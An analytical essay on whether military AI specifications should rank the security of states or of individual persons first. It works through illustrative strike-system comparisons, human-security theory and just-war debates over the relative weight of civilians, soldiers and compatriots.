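# Whose security should defence AI be specified to protect: states or persons?

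## The choice between protecting states and protecting persons

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed a person's perception or judgement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses the term broadly. Its *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* lists autonomous weapons, tools that advise commanders, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Each system has a specification, which sets out what the system should achieve, what it may not do and how its owners will judge it. The specification also settles, openly or by default, whose safety comes first. A state-first specification ranks the state's aims and its own people above the safety of other persons, within the law, while a person-first specification ranks the safety of individuals of any nationality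 above the state's military aims.

Suppose an army has four versions of a system that recommends strikes on rocket launchers in an enemy town. It runs each version through the same simulation, with a hundred launchers to find. The simulation carries out every recommended strike, and military lawyers review every recommendation afterwards. The figures are illustrative.

| Version | Minutes from sighting to recommendation | Launchers destroyed | Recommendations the lawyers judge unlawful | Civilians killed in the town |
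|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 70 | 4 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 2 | 24 |
| C | 25 | 80 | 0 | 12 |
| D | 40 | 60 | 0 | 4 |

If an army chooses by speed, it buys A, which suits a commander who worries that the launchers will move. If it chooses by mission success, it buys B, which benefits the state fighting the war and that state's own towns within range of the rockets. Legal compliance gives the townspeople some protection and shields the state and its officers from blame, but it does not distinguish C from D. If the army chooses by the number of civilians spared in the town, it buys D. The townspeople gain most from that choice, but it leaves people within range of the forty launchers that D misses worse off.

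Real systems are often presented to the public with the first two kinds of score. British forces tried out Project ASGARD, a prototype targeting system, during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), it was promoted as a way to double the army's lethality by cutting the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. Neither figure shows how people near the targets would fare.

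### The referent of security

The referent of security is what security policy aims to keep safe, such as a state, a community or an individual. In *The concept of security*, the political scientist David Baldwin (1997) defined security as "a low probability of damage to acquired values". He chose this wording to cover earthquakes as well as military attacks. Building codes, for example, lower the probability of earthquake damage without changing the probability of an earthquake. To apply the definition, people must specify whose security they mean and which values they want to protect. Baldwin allowed the referent to be some, most or all individuals, some, most or all states, or the international system, depending on the problem. He also held that comparing policies requires people to specify how much security they want, against which threats, by what means, at what cost and over what period.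 His list would serve reasonably well as a checklist for drafting a specification.

Human security is the view that security policy should protect individual people, not only states. A 1994 United Nations report brought it to a wide audience. In *Let's Talk About Human Security*, published on the British military site Wavell Room, Toby Fenton calls it "people-centric" and older doctrine "state-centric". Fenton notes in a footnote that security for individuals, for people and for humans might be different things, but does not pursue the point. In *Human Security*, Welch (2022) also avoids prejudging whether "the individual human being" is the best way to name what should be protected.

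A programmer who specifies defence AI to protect persons probably has to choose between minimising total deaths and spreading protection evenly, both of which could be called human security. Suppose an air-defence system has too few interceptors to cover a whole region. If it minimises total deaths, it will guard the crowded city and leave an outlying village undefended, so the villagers will be worse off than they would be under an even spread.

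Baldwin also wrote that a state's pursuit of security may conflict with an individual's, but that this is an empirical fact and not a contradiction in the concept of security. Whether the two conflict in a given operation is therefore an empirical question.

### Objective, constraint and evaluation criterion

A priority can enter a system in three places. The objective is what the system pursues or maximises, such as the number of launchers destroyed. A constraint is a limit the system may not cross, such as a ban on recommending any strike expected to kill more than five civilians. The evaluation criterion is the measure an army uses to judge whether the system is good enough to field or keep in use.

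How well civilians are protected depends on whether they appear in the constraints, the objective or the criterion for choosing a system. The five-death constraint does not distinguish between a strike that would kill nobody and one that would kill four. If civilian deaths are part of the objective instead, every death counts against a strike, but a valuable enough target can outweigh any number of them. The criterion matters because developers tend to improve what their customer measures. An army that writes careful constraints but picks its supplier on speed may end up with a system whose warnings about civilians are slow, rough or easy to skip.

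Many constraints come from rules of engagement, a force's orders on when, against whom and how it may use force. These rules must always comply with the laws of war, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), and they may be stricter. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in the US Army's handbook for its lawyers, says they serve policy and operational purposes as well as a legal one. For example, a government may put certain targets off limits to influence world opinion or to avoid provoking an opponent into escalation. A rule that keeps aircraft away from a village can therefore protect the villagers for the state's sake, and its wording may not show why its drafters chose it. The same chapter says that limits on the force used to accomplish a mission never reduce a commander's right and duty to defend the unit. American rules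 of engagement thus treat the safety of the state's own soldiers differently from the state's other aims.

Policy determines how much stricter the rules of engagement are than the law requires, and policy changes. Savage, in *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran*, reported that the US defence secretary expressed contempt for "stupid rules of engagement" and boasted of having given the military "maximum authorities on the battlefield" in the 2026 war with Iran. If an AI system's constraints had simply copied the rules in force, they would have loosened too.

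Orders written for soldiers may not work for software. The Asser Institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* summarises a 2024 workshop whose participants concluded that AI needs instructions specific to its context, as well as risk assessments and continuing training for operators.

Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are fielding AI faster than anyone can test it, and that simulations and trials only partly show how it fails. The question of what the tests should measure is still unanswered.

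### The legal minimum

Both kinds of specification start from international humanitarian law, the formal name for the law of war. It covers AI as it covers any other means of fighting, and three of its rules govern attacks.

Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and to direct attacks only at the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires planners and commanders to do everything feasible to check that a target is a military one, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

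The law prohibits a weapon, whatever the attack, if its users cannot reliably direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC (2026) thinks this prohibition could cover autonomous weapons that keep changing how they work through machine learning after activation, because their users may be unable to predict what they will do.

These rules exclude only some options. In the example, the lawyers object to the recommendations from A and B but not to those from C and D, although C's would kill three times as many townspeople as D's. The argument between state-first and person-first designs is mostly about how to choose between permitted options like these.

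### Systems that advise and systems that fire

The launcher system is a decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends targets or plans for a human to approve. Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. In the definition used in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), such a weapon reacts to sensor readings that fit a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. It need not contain any AI, so a landmine counts as an autonomous weapon.

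Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, place autonomous weapons and decision-support systems in a targeting cycle with four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only in the mission phase, while decision-support systems can work throughout the cycle, though their use for setting goals is still mostly an aspiration. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, weakens this human check.

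Designers and commanders have to decide in advance how an autonomous weapon will prioritise protecting the state and protecting persons, when they set the types of target it may attack, how long it may operate and over what area. In a decision-support system, the order in which targets are listed can set this priority less visibly. If the software ranks targets by military value alone and shows no estimate of civilian harm, it favours the state's aims, and the officer who approves the top entry may never notice.

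A single machine can fall on either side of the boundary between the two, depending on its mode. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system. In manual mode, the system selects a target and the operator decides whether to fire, while in "auto-fire" mode the system fires by itself. The ICRC reads the law as requiring human beings, in both modes, to determine whether an attack is lawful and to remain accountable for that determination.

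### Whose safety can conflict

"The state" and "persons" are both too coarse for a specification. At least six parties have something at stake.

- The state as an institution, meaning its government, its political independence and its territory. Its survival matters to its people, but it is not the same thing as their survival.
- The state's own civilians, who may live within range of enemy weapons.
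- Its soldiers. Measures that lower their risk go by the name of force protection. Some cost nobody else anything, such as better armour, and some move the risk onto others, as when an army shells a building because it does not want to send infantry inside.
- Foreign civilians, in enemy territory and also in neutral or allied countries.
- Enemy fighters. Soldiers may lawfully attack them, but not once they surrender or once wounds or sickness put them out of the fight.
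- Residents exposed to their own state's security services. Fenton observes that for many people the gravest threats have come from their own government or from others in their own country. Military AI can add to that exposure: Human Rights Watch warns that these systems may draw on indiscriminate data collection amounting to mass surveillance, and points out that human rights law applies in peace as well as war.

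The categories overlap. A dissident in a city under bombardment is one of the state's own civilians, but its security services may also be watching her, so the same camera network could help save her from a missile and help the police find her.

### Which persons come first

If each surviving launcher killed one civilian in the state choosing the system, 30 civilians would die there under version A, 10 under B, 20 under C and 40 under D. Adding the deaths in the town gives totals of 60, 34, 32 and 44.

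"Persons first" now gives several answers. A designer who counts only civilians at home wants B, or C once the law has ruled B out. One who counts only the townspeople wants D, but would prefer no strikes at all. One who counts every civilian equally wants C. If enemy fighters count equally too, and each launcher has a crew of three who die with it, C kills 240 fighters and D kills 180. On that count the best course is to leave the system switched off, since a hundred intact launchers kill a hundred people and every version kills more. Few advocates of human security would accept that result, but "put persons first" does not exclude it unless the designer adds why, or when, fighters count for less.

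A state-first designer drops A and B as unlawful and picks C because it destroys more launchers than D. The person-first designer who counts every civilian equally also picks C, so the two would buy the same system even though they disagree about what it is for.

The two designs can lead to different choices if good shelters cut deaths to one for every five surviving launchers. C then leads to 16 civilian deaths in all and D to 12, so the person-first designer switches to D. The state-first designer may well stay with C, because the launchers still threaten bases, roads and the course of the war. With these figures, the designs differ only when there are fewer than 0.4 deaths per surviving launcher.

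State-first and person-first planners can also agree for a longer-term reason. In Wavell Room's *The Logic of Human Security and Why it Matters*, Fenton argues that insecurity drives people towards violence, so a defence ministry trying to prevent wars has its own reasons to care how safe people feel. The argument is plausible for some conflicts, though Fenton concedes that the real-world effect of building human security into defence is hard to assess, let alone measure. A state-first planner following this reasoning would still give low priority to people whose insecurity is unlikely to feed any conflict, whereas a person-first planner would not.

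## Arguments about whether security belongs to states or to individuals

The question of whether planners should care about people whose insecurity threatens no state is older than military AI. Scholars of international relations and several UN bodies have argued over it since the end of the Cold War, and their texts contain most of the reasons people now give for designing defence AI to put states or persons first. Some of these reasons concern what has value in itself, while others concern only who should do the protecting. An argument of the second kind can be sound without showing that states matter more than people.

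### Three official definitions

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) set out the idea of human security in its *Human Development Report 1994*. It criticised governments for having long treated security as the defence of territory and national interests, while most people worried about food, work, crime and disease. It defined human security as safety from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression, and protection from sudden, hurtful disruptions of daily life. It grouped these threats into seven categories.

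| Component | What it means | An example from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | An assured basic income, from work or in the last resort from public funds | Perhaps only a quarter of the world's people had one |
| Food | Physical and economic access to basic food at all times | Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, though food supply per head was 9% higher than in 1941 |
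| Health | Protection from disease, and access to care | Infectious and parasitic diseases killed 17 million people a year in developing countries |
| Environmental | A healthy physical environment | About 1.3 billion people in the developing world lacked clean water in 1990 |
| Personal | Safety from physical violence | Torture, war, street crime, domestic abuse |
| Community | Safe membership of a group that gives identity and support | About half of the world's states had recently seen ethnic strife |
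| Political | Life in a society that honours basic human rights | Repression by soldiers and police, control of the press |

UNDP's 1994 report lists war among seven sources of violence under personal security, just after torture by one's own state. Under political security, UNDP treated heavy military spending as a warning sign, citing Iraq and Somalia, which in 1980 spent eight and five times as much, respectively, on their armed forces as on education and health. It also wrote that human security "cannot be brought about through force, with armies standing against armies". Anyone who cites the report in favour of a more careful strike system is therefore borrowing from an organisation that wanted governments to buy fewer weapons. Even so, UNDP asked for an end to the exclusive stress on territorial security, not for territorial security to be abandoned.

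Nine years later, *Human Security Now* (2003) offered a shorter definition, in which the aim is "to protect the vital core of all human lives" in ways that enhance freedom and fulfilment. The report came from the Commission on Human Security, an independent body that Japan had initiated, co-chaired by Sadako Ogata, a former UN refugee chief, and the economist Amartya Sen. The Commission described the vital core as a set of elementary rights and freedoms but declined to list them, because what people consider vital varies between individuals and societies. A programmer cannot test software against an unwritten list, though leaving it unwritten may be reasonable in political philosophy.

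The Commission called the state "the fundamental purveyor of security", presented human security as a complement to state security, and held that neither is attainable without the other. If that were literally true, nobody would have to choose between state-first and person-first designs, since each would deliver both. But Ogata's own contribution to the volume describes people "held hostage to protect state security needs", citing, among other examples, the destruction of civilian property in the Jenin refugee camp in 2002. Frene Ginwala, the speaker of South Africa's National Assembly, said more carefully in the same volume that security between states is necessary for the security of people but does not guarantee it.

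In September 2012 the UN General Assembly adopted a "common understanding" of human security by consensus, as UN News (2012) reported. The resolution, *Follow-up to paragraph 143 on human security of the 2005 World Summit* (2012), keeps the concept broad by entitling all individuals to freedom from fear and freedom from want. Many of its other clauses reassure governments that human security does not replace state security, creates no new legal obligations and does not entail the threat or use of force. The resolution also distinguishes human security from the responsibility to protect, the principle that other states may have to act when a government fails to shield its people from genocide and similar crimes. Governments keep primary responsibility for the survival, livelihood and dignity "of their citizens", and outsiders help on request.

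Some critics charge that states had co-opted the idea by then. Either way, the resolution gives little support to a person-first specification for weapons. The General Assembly did not address how an army should weigh foreign civilians, and it left each government mainly responsible for its own people, even a government that endangers them.

### Freedom from fear, or from want as well

Roland Paris complained that such a broad concept was too vague to use, and some of its supporters have tried to narrow it. On the narrow reading, human security is freedom from violence, or "freedom from fear". The broad reading adds freedom from want. The development scholar Gasper ranks the definitions from broad to narrow, with that of Neil MacFarlane and Yuen Foong Khong as the narrowest. They count only threats to physical survival from organised, intentional violence.

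Researchers tend to prefer the narrow reading because it lets them study causes. If poverty is human insecurity by definition, asking whether poverty causes human insecurity makes little sense. The Human Security Centre, a Canadian research group, conceded in *What Is Human Security?* that the broad reading may help advocates, but pointed out that researchers had rarely used UNDP's version to guide their programmes. Keith Krause gave a more practical reason in *Human Security: An Idea Whose Time Has Come?* (2005), arguing that human development cannot advance without attention to people's basic security.

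Supporters of the broad reading can point to the death toll. By the Commission's figures, violence killed more than 800,000 people a year at the start of the century, while accident and illness caused more than 22 million preventable deaths in 2001, roughly 27 times as many. Anyone who values security because it protects people needs a reason to disregard the larger figure. In *‘The Utility of Human Security’*, Bellamy and McDonald (2002) also objected to narrowing the concept, replying to two scholars who had tried to do so.

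For a weapon, the broad and narrow readings differ over indirect harm. Suppose an army considers bombing a power station that runs the enemy's radar. The strike would kill nobody immediately, but the town's water pumps would stop and forty people would die of disease over the following months. Those deaths clearly count on the broad reading but may not on a narrow one, although someone who holds the narrow reading could answer that the bombing was violence and caused the deaths. An instruction to "protect people from violence" does not specify how indirect a harm the software should count.

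### The person-first argument

*Security and emancipation* (1991), by Ken Booth of Aberystwyth University, made the philosophical case that security belongs to individuals. Booth defined security as the absence of threats, and emancipation as freeing people from whatever stops them doing what they would freely choose, including war, poverty, poor education and political oppression. He called security and emancipation "two sides of the same coin" (quoted in E-International Relations' *World Security in the 21st Century*).

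His argument against putting the state first goes roughly like this:

1. People are ends in themselves, an idea Booth takes from Kant.
2. States are means. They deserve protection because they keep people safe, and only as far as they do.
3. Many states do not keep people safe, and some attack their own inhabitants.
4. So where the security of a state and the safety of people diverge, the safety of people should come first.

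Booth compares the state to a house, which needs maintenance, but it makes no sense to spend so much guarding it against floods, damp and burglars that the people inside suffer. He wrote that for countless millions the main threat was their own state and not "the enemy", and he asked whether anyone could improve security by making the regimes of Hitler, Stalin or Saddam Hussein the thing to secure. UNDP cites a 1993 Amnesty International survey that found repression, systematic torture, ill treatment or disappearances in 110 countries. Booth also argued that states are too varied, from the United States to Tuvalu, to be the basis of one theory. That seems his weakest point here, because a planner writes a specification for one particular state.

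This disagreement arose in Britain in the early 1980s over nuclear missiles. Margaret Thatcher wanted the missiles to guarantee British sovereignty against the Soviet Union. Booth sided with the women who protested at the Greenham Common missile base, who thought that people could survive a foreign occupation but not a nuclear war. The women fixed family photographs and teddy bears to the fence to show what was at risk.

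The house analogy shows that a government should not sacrifice its own people to its institutions, but it does not cover what those people may do to their neighbours. That question matters more for a system that recommends strikes on a foreign town. To answer it, Booth needs his Kantian premise to apply to everyone, and he clearly thinks it does. He adds the factual claim that people achieve stable security only when they do not deprive others of it. The collapse of the Cold War order in eastern Europe fits this claim, but that order had lasted some forty years, longer than most defence planners look ahead.

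### Scale and defeat

One can agree that states are means and still reject Booth's conclusion, because neither villagers nor a charity can run an air-defence network. Barry Buzan, whose book *People, States and Fear* shaped the modern study of security, drew on Thomas Hobbes to argue that people without a government threaten one another and so form a state, which then threatens them too. He did not think this contradiction made individuals the right starting point for international security. *Re-thinking (in)security discourses from a critical perspective* (2015) quotes him as saying that security is primarily about "the fate of human collectivities" and only secondarily about individuals' personal safety.

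The argument from scale is about who should act. It gives someone who cares only about persons a good reason to want capable states, with radar and trained crews. But a state large enough to protect millions of people can also kill them, and the argument doesn't settle what such a state should do when pursuing one of its aims would lead to more deaths than it prevents.

A better argument is that a defeated state protects nobody. When UNDP's field staff asked people around the world what made them feel secure, a primary school pupil in Kuwait, recalling the Iraqi invasion, replied, "If a country is at war, how are people supposed to feel secure?" Booth himself accepts Kuwait as a real case of the traditional threat to territory. Hannah Arendt, writing about stateless refugees after the Second World War, argued that the rights people supposedly have by being human meant little when no political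 community would guarantee them.

The strength of this argument depends on the war. Occupation can bring massacres or little more than a change of government, and the defeat of Hitler's regime saved many of the people that the regime had threatened. The argument is also much weaker when applied to a single strike. Suppose that defeat would kill 100,000 civilians. A strike that lowers the chance of defeat by one in 10,000 then saves ten lives on average, so someone who counts all civilians equally could accept up to nine expected deaths from it. If the strike lowers the chance by one in a million, it saves a tenth of a life on average, and one expected death is already too many. Considering a thousand such strikes together doesn't change this, because the deaths add up too, unless the strikes achieve more together than they would separately.

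Some state-first thinkers will reject this arithmetic. They may hold that a defeated nation loses something, such as self-government, that a count of deaths cannot measure. The person-first side most needs to answer this claim about ultimate value. Booth could say that self-government matters because people want to live under it, which would make it part of their security. But then deaths would be the wrong unit for his side too, and a person-first designer would have to decide how many lives a people's independence is worth.

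### Duties to citizens

Officials also owe their fellow citizens duties that they do not owe everyone else. The General Assembly assumed this when it made each government responsible for its own people. A programmer who works for a defence ministry arguably has these duties too.

In his contribution to *Human Security Now*, Sen distinguishes perfect obligations, which make specific demands on particular people or institutions, from imperfect ones, which are general demands on anyone in a position to help. A state's duty to provide basic support at home is a perfect obligation. Its duty to relieve hunger abroad is often imperfect, since many other states could help instead. But the duty not to kill a foreign civilian falls specifically on whoever is about to fire. A state's special duties to its own people therefore justify buying interceptors for its own cities first more easily than bombing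 a foreign city with less care.

Special duties to compatriots may also be a division of labour. If every government protects its own people, everyone has a protector, and nobody needs to believe that compatriots' lives are worth more. On this view, the duty is again about who should act. The arrangement fails people whose state is too weak to protect them, people whose state attacks them and people who have no state. The claim that compatriots do count for more needs a different argument.

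### How a security label can license force

Buzan is also a founder of the Copenhagen School, which studies how ordinary problems become security problems. He, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described the process in a 1998 book. Someone with authority declares that something valued faces a threat to its existence and demands extraordinary measures. If the audience accepts this, the speaker has "securitised" the issue, and officials may do things that normal politics would not allow.

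Buzan sees this as a reason to distrust human security. He argues that when campaigners recast human rights as security, they reinforce the idea that security is the goal. He thinks it is usually better to move an issue back into normal politics. The official texts partly support this worry. UNDP listed illegal migration, along with drugs and terrorism, as a form in which poverty crosses borders. The Commission included "massive population movements" among the menaces from which citizens need protection. A border force could quote either passage to justify a request for surveillance drones, and the migrants being watched would be among the least secure people in the world.

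This objection helps the state-first side less than it might seem to. Booth points out that third-world regimes used "national security" as a cover for repression, so the suspicion applies at least as well to the security of states. The effect of protecting persons also depends on how a designer specifies it. A limit on the number of civilians a strike may kill makes an army use less force, while an objective such as "find and remove threats to civilians" could make it use more, since there is no end of such threats. The securitisation argument is therefore a reason to include concern for persons as a constraint on a system and to be wary of making it the system's objective.

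### Which individual?

Buzan also objected that human security makes the individual the only thing to be secured, which excludes the claims of nations, cultures and the natural environment. A designer who says "protect the individual" could mean any of three kinds of individual. Hobbes's individual is self-interested, and keeping him safe may well make other people less safe. A citizen's safety depends on a particular state, and protecting it may make foreigners less safe. The individual in UNDP's report is a member of humanity whose claims hold everywhere.

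Many people would now choose the universal version, but it has a short history. The American declaration of 1776 and the French one of 1789 proclaimed the rights of all men, but neither was meant to give full equality even to everyone in its own country. Newman (2010) thinks, in *Critical human security studies*, that writers on human security have mostly been uncritical of their own concepts and that this has limited their influence on the field.

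People also live in groups, so protecting each person from injury may not be enough. If an army evacuated a village without hurting anyone and then levelled it, along with its shrine and graveyard, most of the villagers would say they had lost something that security should have covered. UNDP included community security for this sort of reason, though it noted that communities can also oppress their members, for instance through bonded labour. The Commission kept the individual at the centre because any larger unit, even a household, may discriminate against its members. A designer could respect both points by asking what each villager loses when the village is destroyed.

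The objection does bear on ultimate value, because groups may matter in ways that do not reduce to their members. Even if they do, this gives the state no special standing, since it is one of many groups to which people belong and sometimes destroys others.

### Valuing persons and instructing for the state

Someone can believe that only persons ultimately matter and still want defence AI to put the state first. Similarly, a defence lawyer in a criminal trial puts the client first, and few people think this is because the client matters more than the victim. The usual justification is that trials are fairer to everyone when each side has an advocate.

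Suppose that over a campaign a state-first defence AI would lead to 40 civilian deaths, counting both sides, and that a person-first system, which refuses strikes near homes, would lead to 30. If the enemy notices the refusals and moves its launchers among the houses, more launchers would survive, more townspeople would live next to them, and the person-first system would lead to 60 deaths. If the chance that the enemy adapts is *p*, the person-first system's expected deaths are 30 + 30*p*, which exceeds 40 when *p* is above one in three. In that case, a designer who counts every civilian equally should give the state-first instruction, and could on the same grounds reject Mary Kaldor's proposal to reverse soldiers' rules of engagement in civilians' favour.

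Poor forecasting could have the same effect. If software is bad at predicting the distant consequences of a strike, software told to serve the state within the law may do less damage than software told to weigh everybody's interests. This is a guess about software, and better forecasts would weaken the argument.

This reasoning works only for a state whose success protects people. A state-first system would have helped Iraq occupy Kuwait in August 1990. Governments write specifications before they know which wars they will fight, and a government may later turn the system on its own population. A company that sells the system abroad would have to judge whether each customer's success protects people, and that could change after the sale.

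## Ethical arguments about whose lives count for more in war

Special duties to compatriots do not determine how much harm an army may do to foreigners while defending its own people, or how much danger its soldiers should accept to spare those foreigners.

Suppose fighters are shooting from the roof of an apartment building in a foreign town. Shelling the building would probably kill six residents, while sending infantry inside would probably kill one resident and two of the army's soldiers. Shelling would therefore be likely to spare two soldiers but kill five more residents.

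### Kasher and Yadlin's ranking

In 2005 Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, a major general in the Israeli army, published a doctrine for democratic states fighting terrorism. They wanted the state to minimise injury to people in this order:

1. Its own citizens who are not fighting.
2. Foreigners who have no part in terrorism and are under the state's effective control.
3. Its own soldiers in combat.
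4. Foreigners who have no part in terrorism and are not under its effective control.
5. Foreigners with an indirect part in terrorism, such as a preacher who praises past suicide bombers.
6. Foreigners with a direct part in it, whom the army may injure or kill as far as it needs to.

Under the ranking, a villager's life counts for more than the soldiers' lives if the army has effective control of her village, which is the legal test for occupation, and for less if the army is still fighting its way in. The ranking applies only where the state did not cause the militants to be among bystanders.

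Kasher and Yadlin deny that a soldier's life counts for less because he fights. They regard a soldier as "a citizen in uniform", in Israel often a conscript, and argue that the state needs a compelling reason to endanger him. Where the state controls a territory, they hold it responsible for everyone's safety there. Where it doesn't control the territory, they hold others responsible for militants mixing with bystanders, so the state lacks a compelling reason to endanger its soldiers. In the example, the army would warn the residents and then shell the building, provided the expected deaths were proportionate to the military benefit.

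The doctrine also has a rule for threats that are improbable or whose probability is unknown. The army should compare the worst possible outcome of each course of action and choose the least bad, judged by the ranking. Taken alone, this rule strongly favours force, however unlikely the threat, because the worst result of holding fire is that citizens die, and they rank above the foreigners who would die in a needless strike. Kasher and Yadlin also propose rules that favour restraint, including one that gives civilian harm more weight as the benefit of a strike becomes less likely. A system programmed with only the ranking and the worst-case rule would be harsher than the doctrine they proposed.

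McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, objects that if soldiers' lives are as precious as anyone else's, it follows only that they count equally with foreign civilians' lives, not that they come first. He compares the state's duty to its soldiers with a mother's duty to her son. If she sends him on a dangerous errand and tells him to protect himself even at bystanders' expense, her duty to him gives him no new right to hurt them. He also points out that Palestinian fighters, however just their cause, have no state whose duty to them could give them such a permission.

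The analogy with a mother also applies to software. A ministry cannot make a strike permissible by telling a programmer to put its troops first.

It is hard to tell how far the Israeli army followed the doctrine. McMahan thinks it reasonable to assume that the planners of the 2008–09 invasion of Gaza took it into account. According to *The Most Moral Army in the World*, a critique of the doctrine, the army does not appear to have published the new code in full.

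### The same care for everyone's civilians

The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 with four versions of a scenario in which Hezbollah fighters seize an Israeli kibbutz and the Israeli army has to retake it. The people trapped inside are Israelis in the first version, American supporters of Israel in the second and American protesters against its policies in the third. In the fourth, the Israelis have escaped and Hezbollah has brought in Lebanese villagers as human shields. Margalit and Walzer think the soldiers should take the same risks in every version. *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality* quotes them as saying that whatever harm Israel would accept to its own captured citizens "should be the moral limit in the other cases too".

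Kasher and Yadlin answered in The New York Review of Books that a kibbutz inside Israel is under Israel's effective control, so their doctrine already protects everyone in it. Margalit and Walzer replied that an army does not control a place it has to attack. That seems right, but if soldiers must take risks for foreigners in a kibbutz that Hezbollah holds, it is unclear why the ranking does not require the same in a Lebanese village that Hezbollah holds.

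The two sides also disagreed about warnings. Kasher and Yadlin accepted that an army should take on burdens to spare bystanders, but held that these need not include danger to soldiers. They cited leaflets, non-lethal warning fire and more than 150,000 phone calls in Gaza. Margalit and Walzer recalled the American "free-fire zones" in Vietnam, where some civilians stayed despite repeated warnings because they were old or sick, were caring for someone who was, or had nowhere to go. To find out whether people have left, an army has to look, which usually puts soldiers at risk.

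Some foreigners may even be owed more than equal care. McMahan imagines a government that plans to kill fifty of a hundred prisoners, chosen at random. Rescuers can stop it by a method that kills five of the prisoners or by one that kills five neutral bystanders. He thinks they should choose the method that kills prisoners, because it still raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50% to 95%, whereas the bystanders gain nothing from the rescue. By the same argument, Israeli hostages have some reason to accept the dangers of their own rescue, but villagers whom nobody is rescuing do not.

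### How much danger soldiers should accept

An army that treats all civilians equally could still treat them all badly. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, tries to say how much care is enough. He compares fighting from a distance with fighting at close quarters and divides the extra risk that distance puts on civilians by the risk that it spares soldiers. He calls the result the risk transfer ratio. In the apartment building example, the ratio is five divided by two, or 2.5. Luban argues that a ratio above one treats soldiers' lives as worth more than civilians', so the army should not shell the building.

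Luban considers the case of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out. Suppose that a warning gives him a 50% chance of being killed or injured if there are Germans below, but that only one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans and the rest hold civilians. His risk per cellar is then 5%. Without a warning, any civilians below are certain to be killed or injured, so Luban puts the ratio of their risk to his at 20 to 1. Averaging over all the cellars, with one person in each, gives 18 to 1, which hardly changes the conclusion. Luban adds that the size of the risk matters too, and that a 50% chance of death or injury might be too much to ask of anyone.

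Luban thinks soldiers should often accept ratios below one, because their own violence creates the danger and whoever creates a danger should be readier to bear it than a bystander. Taking risks for others is also part of a soldier's profession, as it is of a firefighter's. Suppose shelling would kill two residents, while an infantry assault would kill one resident and two soldiers. The assault would save one resident but lose two soldiers, a ratio of one half. Someone who only counts lives equally would shell, since fewer people would die, but Luban might well send in the infantry. Bohrer and Osiel classify his position as holding that all lives have equal value, which describes his upper limit better than it describes his view of the profession.

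An Israel National News article defending Kasher and Yadlin's approach included the claim that no army would endanger its soldiers to avoid hitting a terrorist's neighbours whom it had already warned. Luban had asked ethics teachers at the US Military Academy a similar question. Three majors who had fought in Iraq all thought soldiers should accept some extra risk, and one insisted that a soldier "must not treat his own life as more valuable" than a civilian's. Luban admits that the sample is small and unrepresentative.

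Conscripts are a harder case, since they did not choose to be soldiers. A letter to The New York Review of Books made this point about the Israeli army. McMahan replies to such worries that people can have a duty to serve when they are needed for a just war and the draft is fair, and that the duty to take risks comes with the job. He concedes that this reasoning fails for people conscripted unjustly.

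Soldiers' survival also affects the outcome of the war. Luban considers it double counting to value a soldier both as a person and as a military asset, and he notes that a dead civilian might have been a surgeon who would have saved thousands. McMahan allows an exception when keeping soldiers alive is necessary to win a just war and so prevents more wrongful deaths later. McMahan's view seems better here, because a commander with one company left to hold a city can reasonably consider how losing that company would affect the city's defence. Few individual strikes, however, involve a situation like that.

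### Killing and failing to save

Much of the case for favouring compatriots comes from examples of rescue. Margalit and Walzer accept that Israel could risk soldiers to free its citizens at Entebbe, in Uganda, without owing the same to citizens of other states. In reply to Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues, they also deny that the United States owes Afghans what it owes Americans in matters such as health care. They demand equal care when soldiers are attacking.

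Luban makes the same distinction between two meanings of "protect". He argues that soldiers have a special duty to protect their compatriots from the enemy's violence, but that they owe everyone protection from the violence they themselves inflict. He compares taking less care to avoid harming foreigners to driving less carefully abroad because the pedestrians are foreign. Soldiers may still take heroic risks for their own people, since his argument concerns only the minimum they owe to everyone.

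Thomas Hurka, a Canadian philosopher, thinks some partiality is permissible even when it involves killing. He imagines a father who can save his daughter from an attacker only with a grenade that will also kill a bystander. Hurka thinks the father may throw it, even if it kills somewhat more than one bystander. But the father may not kill as many strangers to save her as he could permissibly leave to die. Similarly, Hurka thinks a state may kill somewhat more enemy civilians, as a side effect, than the number of its own civilians it saves, though he gives no exact ratio.

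Hurka reaches a different answer for soldiers. They are compatriots, which counts in their favour, but they have accepted a risk of death that foreign civilians have not. He judges that these considerations roughly cancel out, so an army may trade its soldiers' lives against foreign civilians' at about one to one. He would therefore oppose shelling the apartment building in the original example, but would probably permit it if the ratio were one half.

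The grenade case is a weak basis for a rule about nations. Luban observes that he knows nothing about almost all his fellow citizens and would dislike or fear many of them. In *Partiality and Weighing Harm to Non-Combatants*, David Lefkowitz also rejects the analogy with parents. McMahan shares the intuition that a parent may do such a thing, though he admits he is unsure what to say about it. He thinks the ties between soldiers and their compatriots are far weaker than those between parent and child.

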